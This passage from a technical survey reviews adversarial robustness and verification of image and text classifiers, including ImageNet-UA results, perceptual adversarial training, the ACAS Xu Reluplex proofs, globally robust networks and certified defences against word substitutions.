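| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 0.0 |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 86.1 | 15.3 | 27.7 | 14.2 |

Max-norm training gave the ResNet-50 some protection against the held-out attacks, but much less than it gave against max-norm attacks. The average over the eight held-out attacks overstates the protection against an attacker who can choose among them, because Kaleidoscope alone reduces the max-norm-trained model to 0.7% accuracy.

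Kaufmann and colleagues recommend ℓ2 training as a stronger baseline than max-norm training. In this table, its lead comes entirely from the JPEG attack, against which the ℓ2 network kept 39.7% accuracy and the max-norm network 6.9%. The two networks average 10.2% and 10.4%, respectively, over the other seven attacks. The earlier transfer experiment supports the recommendation better, since ℓ2 training did better there against every kind of attack except max norm.

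Large modern networks score well without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large has no max-norm robustness, yet its UA2 is almost twice that of the ResNet-50 trained against max-norm attacks. This doesn't refute Carlini and colleagues' argument that robustness in a small ball is necessary, because an attacker who can only add snowflakes can't make every change in the ball.

DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of images without labels, has the highest score in the table, but that score may be too high. PGD left it with 15.3% accuracy at a max-norm radius of 4/255, while two stronger attacks from the AutoAttack set together left it with 0.0%. The same two attacks lowered the max-norm ResNet-50's accuracy only from 38.9% to 33.8%. Since the eight held-out attacks also rely on PGD, a better search might reduce DINOv2's lead over the max-norm ViT-base or reverse it.

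When Kaufmann and colleagues applied the eight distortions with random settings, the ordinary ResNet-50 kept 55.2% accuracy and the max-norm one 40.6%. With optimised settings, the ordinary network kept 1.6% and the max-norm one 10.0%, so a test that used only random settings would have ranked the two networks in the wrong order.

The benchmark's attacks are public, so they are unforeseen only if the defender agrees not to look at them. Kaufmann and colleagues forbid training on the eight main attacks and suggest using the other eleven to tune a defence. A defender who follows these rules can still keep adjusting a method until its score on the eight improves. New attacks will then be needed to test whether the method resists anything else.

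### A contest without a perturbation set

ImageNet-UA still starts every attack from a test picture and limits how the attacker may change it. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest without either restriction. Attackers could submit any picture, whether altered, newly photographed or found, as long as people agreed about what it showed.

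The task was to tell birds from bicycles. The organisers wanted a question that people answer reliably for any picture, that a network can answer perfectly on ordinary test images, and that nobody could solve with a hand-written program. A classifier could answer "bird", "bicycle" or abstain. At least three people judged each picture, and an attack succeeded if the classifier named one class while all the judges were certain the picture showed the other. To keep the answers clear, the rules excluded objects that were small, cut off or partly hidden, as well as toys and drawings.

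Classifiers could abstain on every attack, but the organisers required correct answers on 80% of a private set of ordinary pictures to stop them from abstaining on everything. Defenders had to publish their code and trained networks, and a new entry had to withstand all the attacks submitted before it. Half of the prize money would go to the first defence that made no confident mistakes for 90 days after the organisers offered a prize for breaking it.

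These rules address the 2018 objection more directly than any benchmark with a fixed list of attacks. They don't confine the attacker to a ball, and the defender doesn't know in advance which pictures will matter. But winning would not have proved a defence robust, since 90 days without a successful attack would show only that nobody had found a mistake.

Before the contest, the organisers ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks, two of which changed pixels while the third rotated and shifted the picture. To show that withstanding a fixed list of attacks proves little, they defeated both pixel attacks with a few lines of code that added slight random noise to the input and rounded the output to 0 or 1. One pixel attack followed the boundary between the classes, which the noise kept moving. The other used small changes in the output to estimate how to alter the picture, and the rounding removed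 those changes. A better attack would have broken this defence easily.

The full contest seems never to have started. According to a copy of the project's page on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software, the organisers reported in April 2020 that Chongli Qin and colleagues had claimed to solve the warm-up. The organisers were checking the claim and preparing to launch the full contest. The project's GitHub page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, describes the warm-up as still under way, and Good First Issue's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* entry lists the last code change as 17 September 2020.

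### Training within a learned visual distance

A defender who can't list the attacks might describe what they have in common. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) start from the idea that many attacks are meant to go unnoticed, and train models against all changes that look small to a person. Nobody can compute how different two pictures look to people, so their method uses an approximation called LPIPS.

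To calculate LPIPS, one runs both pictures through a neural network and records the activity of its units in every layer. At each position in the image, the recorded values are rescaled to a total length of 1, and each layer's values are then divided by the square root of the layer's width times its height, so that large layers don't dominate. If φ(x) is the resulting long list of numbers for picture x, the distance is

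d(x, x') = ‖φ(x) − φ(x')‖₂.

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) is adversarial training in which the attacker may choose any image x' with d(x, x') ≤ ε, where d is a distance computed by a neural network. That network can be a separate one or the classifier itself. If it is the classifier, the perturbation set changes during training.

A single limit on LPIPS can cover very different image changes. Laidlaw and colleagues measured pixel attacks, JPEG attacks, warps and recolourings, and found that their norms varied greatly while their LPIPS distances were similar. A norm ball large enough to include all of them would have been far too large for training.

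They also compared the LPIPS distance with human judgement. Online workers saw an original and an attacked picture for one second each, with a short blank in between, and said whether the two were the same. The study covered seven attacks at three sizes each and collected about 14,000 answers. The share of "different" answers correlated at 0.94 with the average LPIPS distance, computed using an older network called AlexNet. This supports LPIPS as a measure of whether people notice a change, at least for the kinds of change in the study.

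The next table shows accuracy in per cent on 100 ImageNet classes. "All five" is the share of images that the network classified correctly under all five attacks in the columns before it. The last column gives accuracy under the strongest perceptual attack, which searches within a limit on LPIPS.

| Training | Unaltered | Max norm | ℓ2 | JPEG | Warps | Recolouring | All five | Perceptual attack |
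|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max norm | 81.7 | 55.7 | 3.7 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 37.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| ℓ2 | 75.3 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 56.6 | 22.8 | 31.2 | 12.3 | 0.5 |
| PAT | 72.6 | 45.0 | 37.7 | 53.0 | 51.3 | 45.1 | 32.5 | 2.4 |

A network trained with PAT classified 32.5% of images correctly under every one of the five attacks, although PAT used none of them in training. Its improvement over ℓ2 training came from warps and recolouring, and it did slightly worse against the other three attacks. On CIFAR-10, the best PAT network reached 27.8% accuracy against four attacks together, compared with 21.4% for a network trained on whichever of the four was most damaging to each image. PAT took a quarter of the training time, but its accuracy on unaltered images was 71.6%, compared with 84.0% for the other network.

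The last column shows that the network isn't robust even to the kind of change PAT is meant to cover. Training has to generate millions of attacks, so it uses a quick version of the perceptual attack. The full version found errors on almost every image. PAT therefore provides useful measured robustness to five weaker attacks, but nothing close to a guarantee over an LPIPS ball.

PAT's advantage was also much smaller on ImageNet-UA. Kaufmann and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet classes and reported a UA2 of 26.2%, compared with 25.0% for ℓ2 training in their detailed table, though their main text gives 22.6% for the best norm-trained network. In the tests by Laidlaw and colleagues, PAT's average accuracy over attacks absent from training was 46.4%, compared with 31.5% for ℓ2 training. A likely reason is that warps and recolourings can be subtle, while polygons, rings and snowflakes are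 easy to see.

This is a limit of the approach as well as the network. Laidlaw and colleagues say that patches fall outside their threat model, because a patch can be obvious and still leave the true label unchanged. The same applies to a visibly tinted horse. Extending the distance to cover every change that keeps the label would be hard, because Tramèr and colleagues showed that a perfect distance is as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

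### What theory can promise about an unknown perturbation set

Experiments can only show that robustness carried over to the attacks somebody tried. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022), in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*, asked when it must carry over. For each image x, they distinguish a source set S(x), which the defender trains on, from a target set T(x), which the attacker uses. If the target set lies inside the source set, the defender has foreseen the attack, and the error on T can be no higher than the error on S. They call an attack unforeseen if T(x) contains all of S(x) and more.

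Let L_S be the average over images of the worst loss within S(x), and L_T the same for T(x). The loss is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The theorem splits the classifier into two parts, a feature extractor h, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and a final classifier g, which turns those numbers into class scores. It assumes that

- the output of g changes by at most σ times the change in the features, and
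- the loss changes by at most ρ times the change in that output.

Under these assumptions,

L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T),

where V(h, T), the variation, is the average over images of the largest distance between the features of any two images in T(x). If ρσ = 2 and the variation is 0.1, moving from the source set to the target set can raise the average worst loss by at most 0.2. Dai and colleagues state the result for a training method. If the method produces a network with variation below some limit with a given probability, the bound holds with at least that probability.

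In the proof, the worst image in S(x) also lies in T(x), because T(x) contains S(x). Its features therefore differ from those of the worst image in T(x) by at most the largest feature distance within T(x). The class scores of the two images differ by at most σ times this distance, and their losses differ by at most ρ times that bound. Averaging over all images gives the theorem.

The bound depends on T, which the defender doesn't know. To get around this, Dai and colleagues also assume that there is an "expansion function", which limits the variation over T in terms of the variation over S. This limit shrinks to zero as the variation over S does. If such a function exists, a defender can keep the gap small by training for low variation on S alone.

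For some networks and attacks it does not exist. One example is the earlier classifier that first turns every pixel of a digit black or white. If S is a max-norm ball of radius 0.1, the classifier's features hardly ever change within S, so the variation over S is almost zero. But if T also includes a shift of one pixel, whole strokes move and many features flip. Low variation inside the ball is therefore no evidence of low variation under shifts. The assumption requires the defender to know something about the attack, which the defender wanted to avoid.

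Even where the assumption holds, the theorem bounds an average loss. It doesn't certify the label of any particular image.

The theorem led to a practical method that adds the variation over S to the training loss as a penalty. Dai and colleagues report that combining it with PAT improved accuracy against LPIPS-based attacks by 21%. In the tests by Kaufmann and colleagues, the penalty raised PAT's UA2 from 26.2% to 29.5% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images from 75.0% to 69.4%.

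According to Dai and colleagues, *Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021), by Montasser and colleagues, assumes instead that the defender has no description of the perturbation set but has oracle access to the attacker, so the training method can consult the attacker during training. This could suit a company that faces the same spammers every day and can learn from their messages. It doesn't help against an attack that first appears after training.

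### Results from 2025 and 2026

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 40 pretrained networks as starting points for robust training. It fine-tuned them on six datasets with max-norm attacks at 4/255, then tested them on changes that the fine-tuning had not included, covering 1,440 combinations of network, dataset and training method. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, even though newer designs are more popular. This fits the high UA2 of ConvNeXt-V2, which is also convolutional.

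The held-out changes in that study were milder than those in ImageNet-UA. They were ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and ordinary corruptions such as blur, noise and snow. The corruptions were not optimised to fool the network, and the random versions of the ImageNet-UA attacks showed that networks can cope with a random distortion and still fail against the worst one of the same kind.

Attacks have also improved. In 2020, the max-norm network of Laidlaw and colleagues kept 37.5% accuracy against recolouring. In 2025, Fazlija and colleagues tested a newer recolouring attack that fooled a max-norm network on more than 90% of images. The networks and datasets differ, but a defender who relied on the older figure would probably have been too optimistic.

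Robustness doesn't even carry over well between sizes of the same attack. Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, trained separate CIFAR-10 networks at several max-norm radii. Against attacks of 8/255, the network trained at 1/255 was 20.5% accurate, compared with 43.1% for the one trained at 8/255. But the second network was nine percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

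Their remedy is a single network that takes the expected attack size as a second input and adjusts its features to match. When given the correct size, it reached 93.9% accuracy on unaltered images and 45.2% at 8/255. It also did better than the separate networks at attack sizes it had not been trained on, with 57.6% at 6/255 compared with 54.5% for the best of them.

A defender rarely knows the size of the attack, and Hou and Liu leave that problem to future work. Fixing the attack-size input at 8/255 still gave better average accuracy on CIFAR-10 than any of the separate networks, although accuracy on unaltered images dropped to 87.4%. The method was less successful on TinyImageNet, where the larger of two architectures kept 21.8% accuracy at 8/255, compared with 39.6% for a network trained only for that radius.

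## Unseen points, and proofs over whole input regions

Most of the certificates discussed so far apply to one image each. Even if a defender could list every harmless change to that image, the list would guarantee nothing about the next image the classifier receives. In 2018, Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot considered unseen images a greater challenge than listing those changes. A defender can estimate from a sample how many new images will have certificates, or try to prove a property of a whole region of inputs without first choosing an image.

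### Certified accuracy as an estimate

Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the max-norm distance from each MNIST test image to its nearest neighbour, and the smallest was 0.33. A certificate for one test image therefore never covers another at a radius of 0.1, or even 0.3.

The test set can still be used to estimate how often new images will be certified. Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 randomly drawn images and certifies 870 of them with the correct label. The standard error is √(0.87 × 0.13 / 1000) ≈ 0.011, so the 95% margin is about two percentage points. If new images come from the same source, about 85% to 89% of them will be certified with the correct label. Checking 10,000 images would narrow the margin to about 0.7 points. Complete verifiers are slow, which limits the sample size. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen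 made theirs 2.3 times faster on average by verifying similar images together.

The margin is valid only for images drawn at random from the same source as the test set. If new images come from somewhere else, such as a different camera, a larger test set from the old source doesn't help. An attacker who can choose among 20 images from the same source has a 1 − 0.87²⁰ ≈ 94% chance of finding at least one without a certificate for the correct label. To reduce this chance to 5%, the defender would need a certified accuracy of about 99.7%. One of the state-of-the-art CIFAR-10 networks in the 2026 verification competition reached 66% at a radius of 2/255.

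An image without a certificate may be vulnerable, but an attacker still has to find a change that causes an error. An attacker with a copy of the network can run the same verifier to find these images and concentrate on them.

### Ten networks that differ only in their random seed

The two-point margin describes one finished network. Retraining the network voids all the old proofs and may change the certified accuracy greatly. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* compares ten small MNIST networks that differed only in the random seed, which determines random choices in training such as the starting weights. Training stopped when each network reached 99.4% test accuracy. A leading verifier then ran on the same 100 test images for every network, with a limit of five minutes per image. The table shows the percentage of images certified.

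| Max-norm radius | Average of the ten networks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 81.6 | 22.3 |
| 0.007 | 54.3 | 28.9 |
| 0.008 | 22.3 | 20.5 |

The networks' ordinary accuracies had a standard deviation of only 0.057 points, while the gap between the most and least certified networks reached 83 points. Chance in the selection of test images can't explain this, because all ten networks were tested on the same images.

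The choice of radius makes the differences look larger. Average certified accuracy drops from 82% at a radius of 0.006 to 22% at 0.008, a difference in radius of half a brightness level. In this range, a network that resists slightly larger changes than another will have a far higher certified accuracy. On a second task, recognising frost in pictures of Mars's surface, the standard deviations were between 4.9 and 11.8 points.

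The researchers compared these figures with eleven papers on certified robustness that reported improvements of 2 to 10 points without confidence intervals, and concluded that such improvements are unconvincing. This conclusion is too strong, because they tested only networks with ordinary training, and networks trained for certification may vary less from seed to seed. Still, the study gives a good reason to repeat the training several times before claiming a small improvement.

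A defender might train ten networks from different seeds and keep the best one. To test this, the researchers split the 100 images into halves and correlated the networks' results on the two halves. For MNIST the correlation was at least 0.97, so a network that did well on one half also did well on the other. For the Mars pictures it was between 0.31 and 0.83, depending on the radius. With only ten networks, a measured correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true correlation from about −0.4 to 0.8, so it's unclear whether choosing the best seed would work for the Mars pictures.

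### Collision avoidance, where a region has a meaning

A proof over a region doesn't need a test image. In the two-pixel network from the first section, the score is 2·relu(x1 − x2) + relu(x1 + x2 − 0.5) − 0.55. If the left pixel is brighter than the right by at least 0.3, the first term is at least 0.6 and the second can't be negative, so the score is at least 0.05. The network therefore classifies every such picture as positive, seen or unseen. These pictures make up about a quarter of all possible two-pixel pictures, while the ball of radius 0.05 around (0.6, 0.4) makes up 1%.

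In *Reluplex*, Guy Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of this kind for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored the right manoeuvre for each situation in a table of over 2 gigabytes, and wanted to replace it with 45 neural networks that take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLU units and five inputs: the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Two further quantities, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are no longer vertically separated, determine which network to use. The network scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

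One property concerns an intruder that is straight ahead and approaching. Its region contains all inputs for which

- the distance is 1,500 to 1,800 feet,
- the intruder lies within 0.06 radians (about 3.4°) of straight ahead,
- its relative heading is at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost directly towards the aircraft, and
- the aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more and the intruder at 960 or more.

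For every input in this region, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score.

Reluplex looks for an input that violates the property. It represents each ReLU unit by two variables, its values before and after the ReLU. It first looks for numbers that satisfy the network's linear equations, ignoring the rule that connects the two variables, and then repairs broken rules one at a time. If a unit keeps needing repairs, the solver splits the problem into two cases, with the unit on in one and off in the other. The solver has found a counterexample if it satisfies every rule, and the property holds if every case is impossible.

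Trying every combination of on and off for 300 units would mean checking about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cases. For the approaching intruder, Reluplex made 52,080 splits across 42 networks and took about eight hours in total. The table shows the results for all ten properties.

| Situation | Required output | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower | Score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
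| The same | "Clear of conflict" is not the worst advice | 1 | 35 | 0 |
| Intruder straight ahead and approaching | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | Not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| Four situations, one network each | One particular piece of advice | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn | "Clear of conflict" or weak left | 0 | 1 | 0 |

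The solver settled 166 of the 171 cases in about ten days of computing, excluding the time spent on the five that timed out. The violation in the last row was a real fault: the network did not match the table it was meant to replace, and the developers planned to retrain it. The 35 violations in the second row arose because the networks are biased towards their previous advice. The developers decided that this was acceptable, so the proof attempt had revealed an error in the specification.

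These proofs cover infinitely many situations that nobody has simulated, but some of the regions are small. In the example, the aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second. A strong turn changes the heading by only 3° per second, so even good advice would come very late. Each property also concerns only one piece of advice. Guy Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that an aircraft following the advice avoids collisions.

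Their solver also uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic. They monitored the rounding errors but did not guarantee that every verdict is correct. Newer tools still have this problem. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* cites a 2025 benchmark on rounding errors in which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

### Why nobody can write the same rule for pictures

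A distance of between 1,500 and 1,800 feet is a range for one ACAS Xu input. In a photograph, the same distance affects many pixels, whose values also depend on the light, the weather and the colour of the aircraft. A range for each pixel would either exclude real photographs or include a huge number of meaningless images.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Sydney Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) describes this problem for a network that steers an aircraft along a runway. To state the property directly, they would have to define every combination of pixels that looks like a runway, and that definition would itself be a perfect runway detector. Tramèr and colleagues found the same difficulty with a perfect distance.

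Computation is also a problem. The steering task depends on two numbers, the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. Dividing each into 128 ranges gives 16,384 cells to check. The network's input is a picture of only 128 pixels, but dividing each pixel's range in two would give about 3 × 10³⁸ cells.

### Global robustness with the option to abstain

Some researchers avoid having to describe pictures by requiring the same robustness property everywhere. No useful classifier can be locally robust at every point, because some points lie next to the boundary between two classes. In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021) solve this by letting the classifier abstain. They require that for all inputs x₁ and x₂ with ‖x₁ − x₂‖ ≤ ε, the classifier either gives both the same class or abstains on at least one of them.

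Their networks, called GloRo Nets, meet this definition by construction. For each class i, they calculate a number Kᵢ, called a Lipschitz bound, such that changing the input by a distance d changes the score of class i by at most Kᵢ·d, anywhere in the input space. If class j has the highest score y_j, the network also calculates

y_abstain = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + K_j)·ε over all other classes i.

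This assumes that in the worst case the leading class loses as much as possible while a rival gains as much as possible. If y_abstain is higher than y_j, the network abstains. Otherwise, no change to the input of up to ε can alter the predicted class.

In the two-pixel network, a max-norm change of d moves the score by at most 4d, so with ε = 0.05 the network has to abstain whenever the score is between −0.2 and 0.2.

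| Picture | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original (0.6, 0.4) | 0.35 | Positive |
| Mirrored (0.4, 0.6) | −0.05 | Abstain |
| Mirrored and darkened (0.3, 0.5) | −0.25 | Negative |

Any picture labelled "positive" and any labelled "negative" now have scores more than 0.4 apart, so the pictures must differ by more than 0.1. This is true for all two-pixel pictures, including unchecked ones. In general, abstaining with a margin of ε gives global robustness at 2ε.

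The last row shows a remaining failure, in which the network misclassifies the darkened mirror image and doesn't abstain. Global robustness removes the need to choose points in advance, but it uses the same norm, so the Shadow Attack still applies. Leino and colleagues also note that a network that always abstains satisfies the definition. Again, the defender can only estimate from a sample how often a useful network will abstain on new images.

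The networks need special training because the method bounds K by multiplying the most that each layer can stretch its input, and this product is enormous for ordinary networks. Leino and colleagues therefore treat abstaining as an extra class that is never the right answer, which pushes K down during training. The resulting bound on CIFAR-10 was about 16. The table shows their results in per cent.

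| Dataset | ℓ2 radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.0 | 95.7 |
| MNIST | 1.58 | 97.0 | 62.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 77.0 | 58.4 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.14 | 35.5 | 22.4 |

Randomised smoothing had a higher certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 (64.2%), but it took about ten hours to certify the test set, while the GloRo Net took 0.4 seconds. The bound K doesn't depend on the image, so the defender calculates it once, and certifying a new image takes no longer than classifying it. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that methods of this kind support fewer network designs than smoothing and often give smaller certified radii.

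Most networks are less steep around real images than elsewhere, so a single K for the whole input space is usually looser around those images than a local bound. But Leino and colleagues proved that if one classifier has certificates for a finite set of points using a separate bound for each, some other classifier can certify the same points with one global bound. They construct it by making the score rise steadily with distance from a boundary drawn halfway between points of different classes. Training may not find such a network, and the theorem covers only the chosen points, so it doesn't promise high certified accuracy on new ones.

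In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to networks with one to two billion parameters, trained on ImageNet. These networks improved certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks.

Proving global robustness for a network that was not built for it is much harder. Guy Katz and colleagues tried this with Reluplex by placing two copies of a network side by side and checking whether similar inputs could produce very different outputs, but they succeeded only on small networks. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) considers a weaker property that covers only inputs the network classifies with high confidence. Earlier verifiers for this property could handle at most a few tens of units, while verifiers for local robustness can handle thousands. The new method tracks the difference between the two copies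 directly and outperforms the earlier verifiers.

*Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* also works with differences. Its verifier splits a hard problem according to whether the input to a unit is larger in the first copy or in the second, instead of splitting on each copy separately. It solved more of the 817 test problems than earlier methods did, on a set that included ACAS Xu, handwritten digits and traffic signs. The property has a direct practical meaning for a controller such as ACAS Xu, because similar situations should lead to similar scores, but for photographs it has the weaknesses of the max norm.

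### Learning the harmless changes from examples

To get away from norms, a defender can learn the perturbation set from data. Formulas exist for rotations and brightness, as earlier examples showed, but nobody has an exact formula for how fog or evening light changes a photograph. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, collected pairs of pictures, one with the change and one without. They then trained a generator g, a network that takes a picture x and a list of settings z and produces a changed picture. The perturbation set is

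S(x) = {g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε}.

As in the ImageNet-UA attacks, the limit applies to the settings and not to the pixels.

The generator may fail to reproduce some real changes, so Wong and Kolter measured its coverage by searching the set for the generated picture closest to each real changed one. They proved that the distance between the two will be small if their type of generator, a conditional variational autoencoder, trains well enough.

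A single generator trained on CIFAR-10 pictures with twelve kinds of corruption, including blur, fog, snow and JPEG compression, had an average error of 0.005 on test pictures. If this is the mean squared difference per colour value, which the paper gives as an example of an error measure, a typical value is off by about 0.07, or 18 brightness levels. That is more than twice the usual max-norm radius of 8/255, so a proof over the generated pictures would not automatically cover the real ones.

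The learned set was useful for training. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "New corruptions" are three kinds that the generator was not trained on. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks that search for the worst settings within a given radius.

| Training | Unaltered | The twelve corruptions | New corruptions | Attack, radius 3.9 | Attack, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
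| Max-norm attacks | 89.7 | 71.2 | 80.3 | 50.7 | 23.6 |
| Corrupted pictures | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Attacks within the learned set | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Training on the learned set hardly affected ordinary accuracy, unlike most robust training. It also helped against the new corruptions, though one of these was another kind of blur. The comparison under attack favours the last network, because the attacks use the same generator used to train it.

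The certificates were much weaker. Wong and Kolter applied randomised smoothing to the settings and certified 39.4% of images at radius 3.9, which covers most defocus blur and JPEG compression. Frost, fog and snow need a radius above 5. They certified nothing at 10.2, partly because they had chosen a noise level at which a certificate for that radius required all 10,000 noisy copies to get the same label.

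The proof also seems to leave a gap once the system is in use. Two changes by a learned generator, unlike two brightness shifts, don't generally combine into a single change of the same kind, so the earlier smoothing argument doesn't apply to a picture that an attacker has already changed. The proof therefore applies to changes made to a known original, which a system doesn't have if it receives only the changed picture.

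A chapter of Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), covers deterministic proofs over changes learned by a generator. An earlier version is *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022). As in the verification competition's distribution-shift problems, the verifier treats the generator and the classifier as one network. Generators often end in S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1, and existing verifiers bounded these functions loosely. The new method starts with rough straight-line bounds. If it finds a counterexample that exists only because the bounds are rough, it tightens them at that point and tries again. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained to handle the shift had much higher certified robustness to it than other networks.

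These sets are still local. They replace the ball around a picture with a better shape, but somebody has to supply the picture.

### A generator in place of the camera

Sydney Katz and colleagues used a generator that doesn't need an original picture. Their controller uses a camera on the wing to steer a small aircraft as it taxis at 5 metres per second. They trained the generator on 10,000 runway pictures from a flight simulator. Its four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two settings for other variation, such as how visible the dashes on the centre line are. Its output goes straight into the controller, so the joined network has only those four inputs. Distance and heading, the two that matter for safety, have a physical meaning, as in ACAS Xu.

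The proof covers the whole taxiing process, unlike the ACAS Xu proofs. For each of the 16,384 cells, a verifier finds the smallest and largest steering angles the controller could choose for any position, heading and settings in the cell. The equations of motion then give all the cells the aircraft might reach next. The researchers mark every cell off the runway as unsafe, then every cell from which the aircraft might reach an unsafe one, and so on. Any cell left unmarked is provably safe.

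The aircraft provably stays on the runway from any starting position across the runway's width, provided that its heading is reasonably straight. If it starts within 10° of straight, it reaches a small region near the centre within 16 seconds and stays there. The result is inconclusive when the aircraft starts near the edge and points outwards, probably because it has too little room to turn.

All of this assumes that the camera produces only pictures the generator can produce. The generator has only four inputs, so it covers a tiny part of the 128-dimensional space of pictures, and Sydney Katz and colleagues acknowledge that it's unlikely to match any real picture exactly. They therefore calculated the distance from each training picture to the nearest generated one. One version of the generator did badly on this test because it left out large parts of the centre-line dashes. A proof that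 used this version would have been just as valid but would have covered less of what the camera sees.

The researchers also narrowed the specification when the generator produced strange pictures near the limits of its settings. They reduced the allowed range from ±1 to ±0.8, which hardly affected the distances. The training pictures show 200 metres of one runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. They also left out pixel noise. The proof therefore doesn't cover an attacker who paints something on the runway or edits the camera's output.

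The pictures were also very small. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) reports that the researchers reduced colour images of 200 × 360 pixels to greyscale images of 8 × 16 to make verification feasible, which cut each image from 216,000 values to 128. The 2026 verification competition included generators for larger pictures, of 32 × 32 and 64 × 64 pixels. In the task Ladner and colleagues describe, the generator draws a vehicle at a given distance, a second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the given distance.

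*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) removes the extra settings from the generator, so that each physical state produces exactly one picture. This makes the proof easier, but the proof then covers changes in lighting or markings only if they are part of the state.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) keeps the variation but gives the settings a physical meaning. Its generator reproduced unseen frames more accurately than older generators with up to 130 times as many parameters. Its procedure settled more than 80% of the state space on a colour version of a benchmark for which nobody had reported verification results. Accuracy on unseen frames is stronger evidence than a good match to the training pictures, but those frames test the generator only under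 the conditions in which they were recorded.

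## Text: certified word substitutions and added tokens

Text has no pixel values, so a defender can't put a max-norm ball around a sentence. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of certification methods, describes edit distance as a substitute for the usual norms, which don't apply directly to text. To certify a text classifier, the defender has to specify which edits the attacker may make, such as replacing or adding words. As with images, the guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside that specification.

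### Replacing words from fixed lists

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, trained some classifiers to decide whether an IMDB film review is positive or negative, and others to decide whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. The attacker may replace every word of the review, or of the second sentence, but only with words from fixed lists.

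Each list contains up to eight words whose vectors (numerical representations of words) are close to the original word's vector. The researchers used a vector space that keeps antonyms far apart. They also excluded substitutes that were much too unlikely in context, according to a language model.

The classifier uses its own word vectors, which makes interval bound propagation possible. For each word, Jia and colleagues take the smallest box that contains its vector and those of all its substitutes. If "good" were (0.6, 0.2), "great" (0.8, 0.3) and "decent" (0.5, 0.4), the box would run from 0.5 to 0.8 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. Most of the box corresponds to no word, which loosens the bounds. Jia and colleagues therefore trained an extra layer that rearranges the vectors so that each word and its substitutes fit in a smaller box. Without this layer, they could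 not get a convolutional network above 52.2% certified accuracy on the reviews they used for tuning.

The table shows accuracy in per cent for convolutional networks on 1,000 test reviews.

| Training | Under a search attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9 | 0.1 |
| With random substitutions added | 35.2 | 0.3 |
| With interval bounds | 75.0 | 74.2 |

For the last network, the two figures are less than one percentage point apart, so a better attack or a tighter proof could barely change either one. Its accuracy on unaltered reviews was 81%, compared with 89% for the ordinary network. On the sentence pairs, the best certified accuracy was 72.7%.

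These figures assume that the substitutions do not change the true label. Jia and colleagues rely on an earlier study in which people judged that similar substitutions preserved the label, but some of their own examples are doubtful. In one negative review "worst" became "toughest", and in another "bad" became "wicked". If enough such changes made readers unsure whether a review was positive or negative, the model would still have to predict the original label to be certified.

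The attacker's limit of one replacement per word also matters. If substitutes could themselves be replaced, chains of substitutions would link 19,122 of the 50,000 vocabulary words, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". The set would then contain reviews with the opposite meaning, like the MNIST balls that contained other digits.

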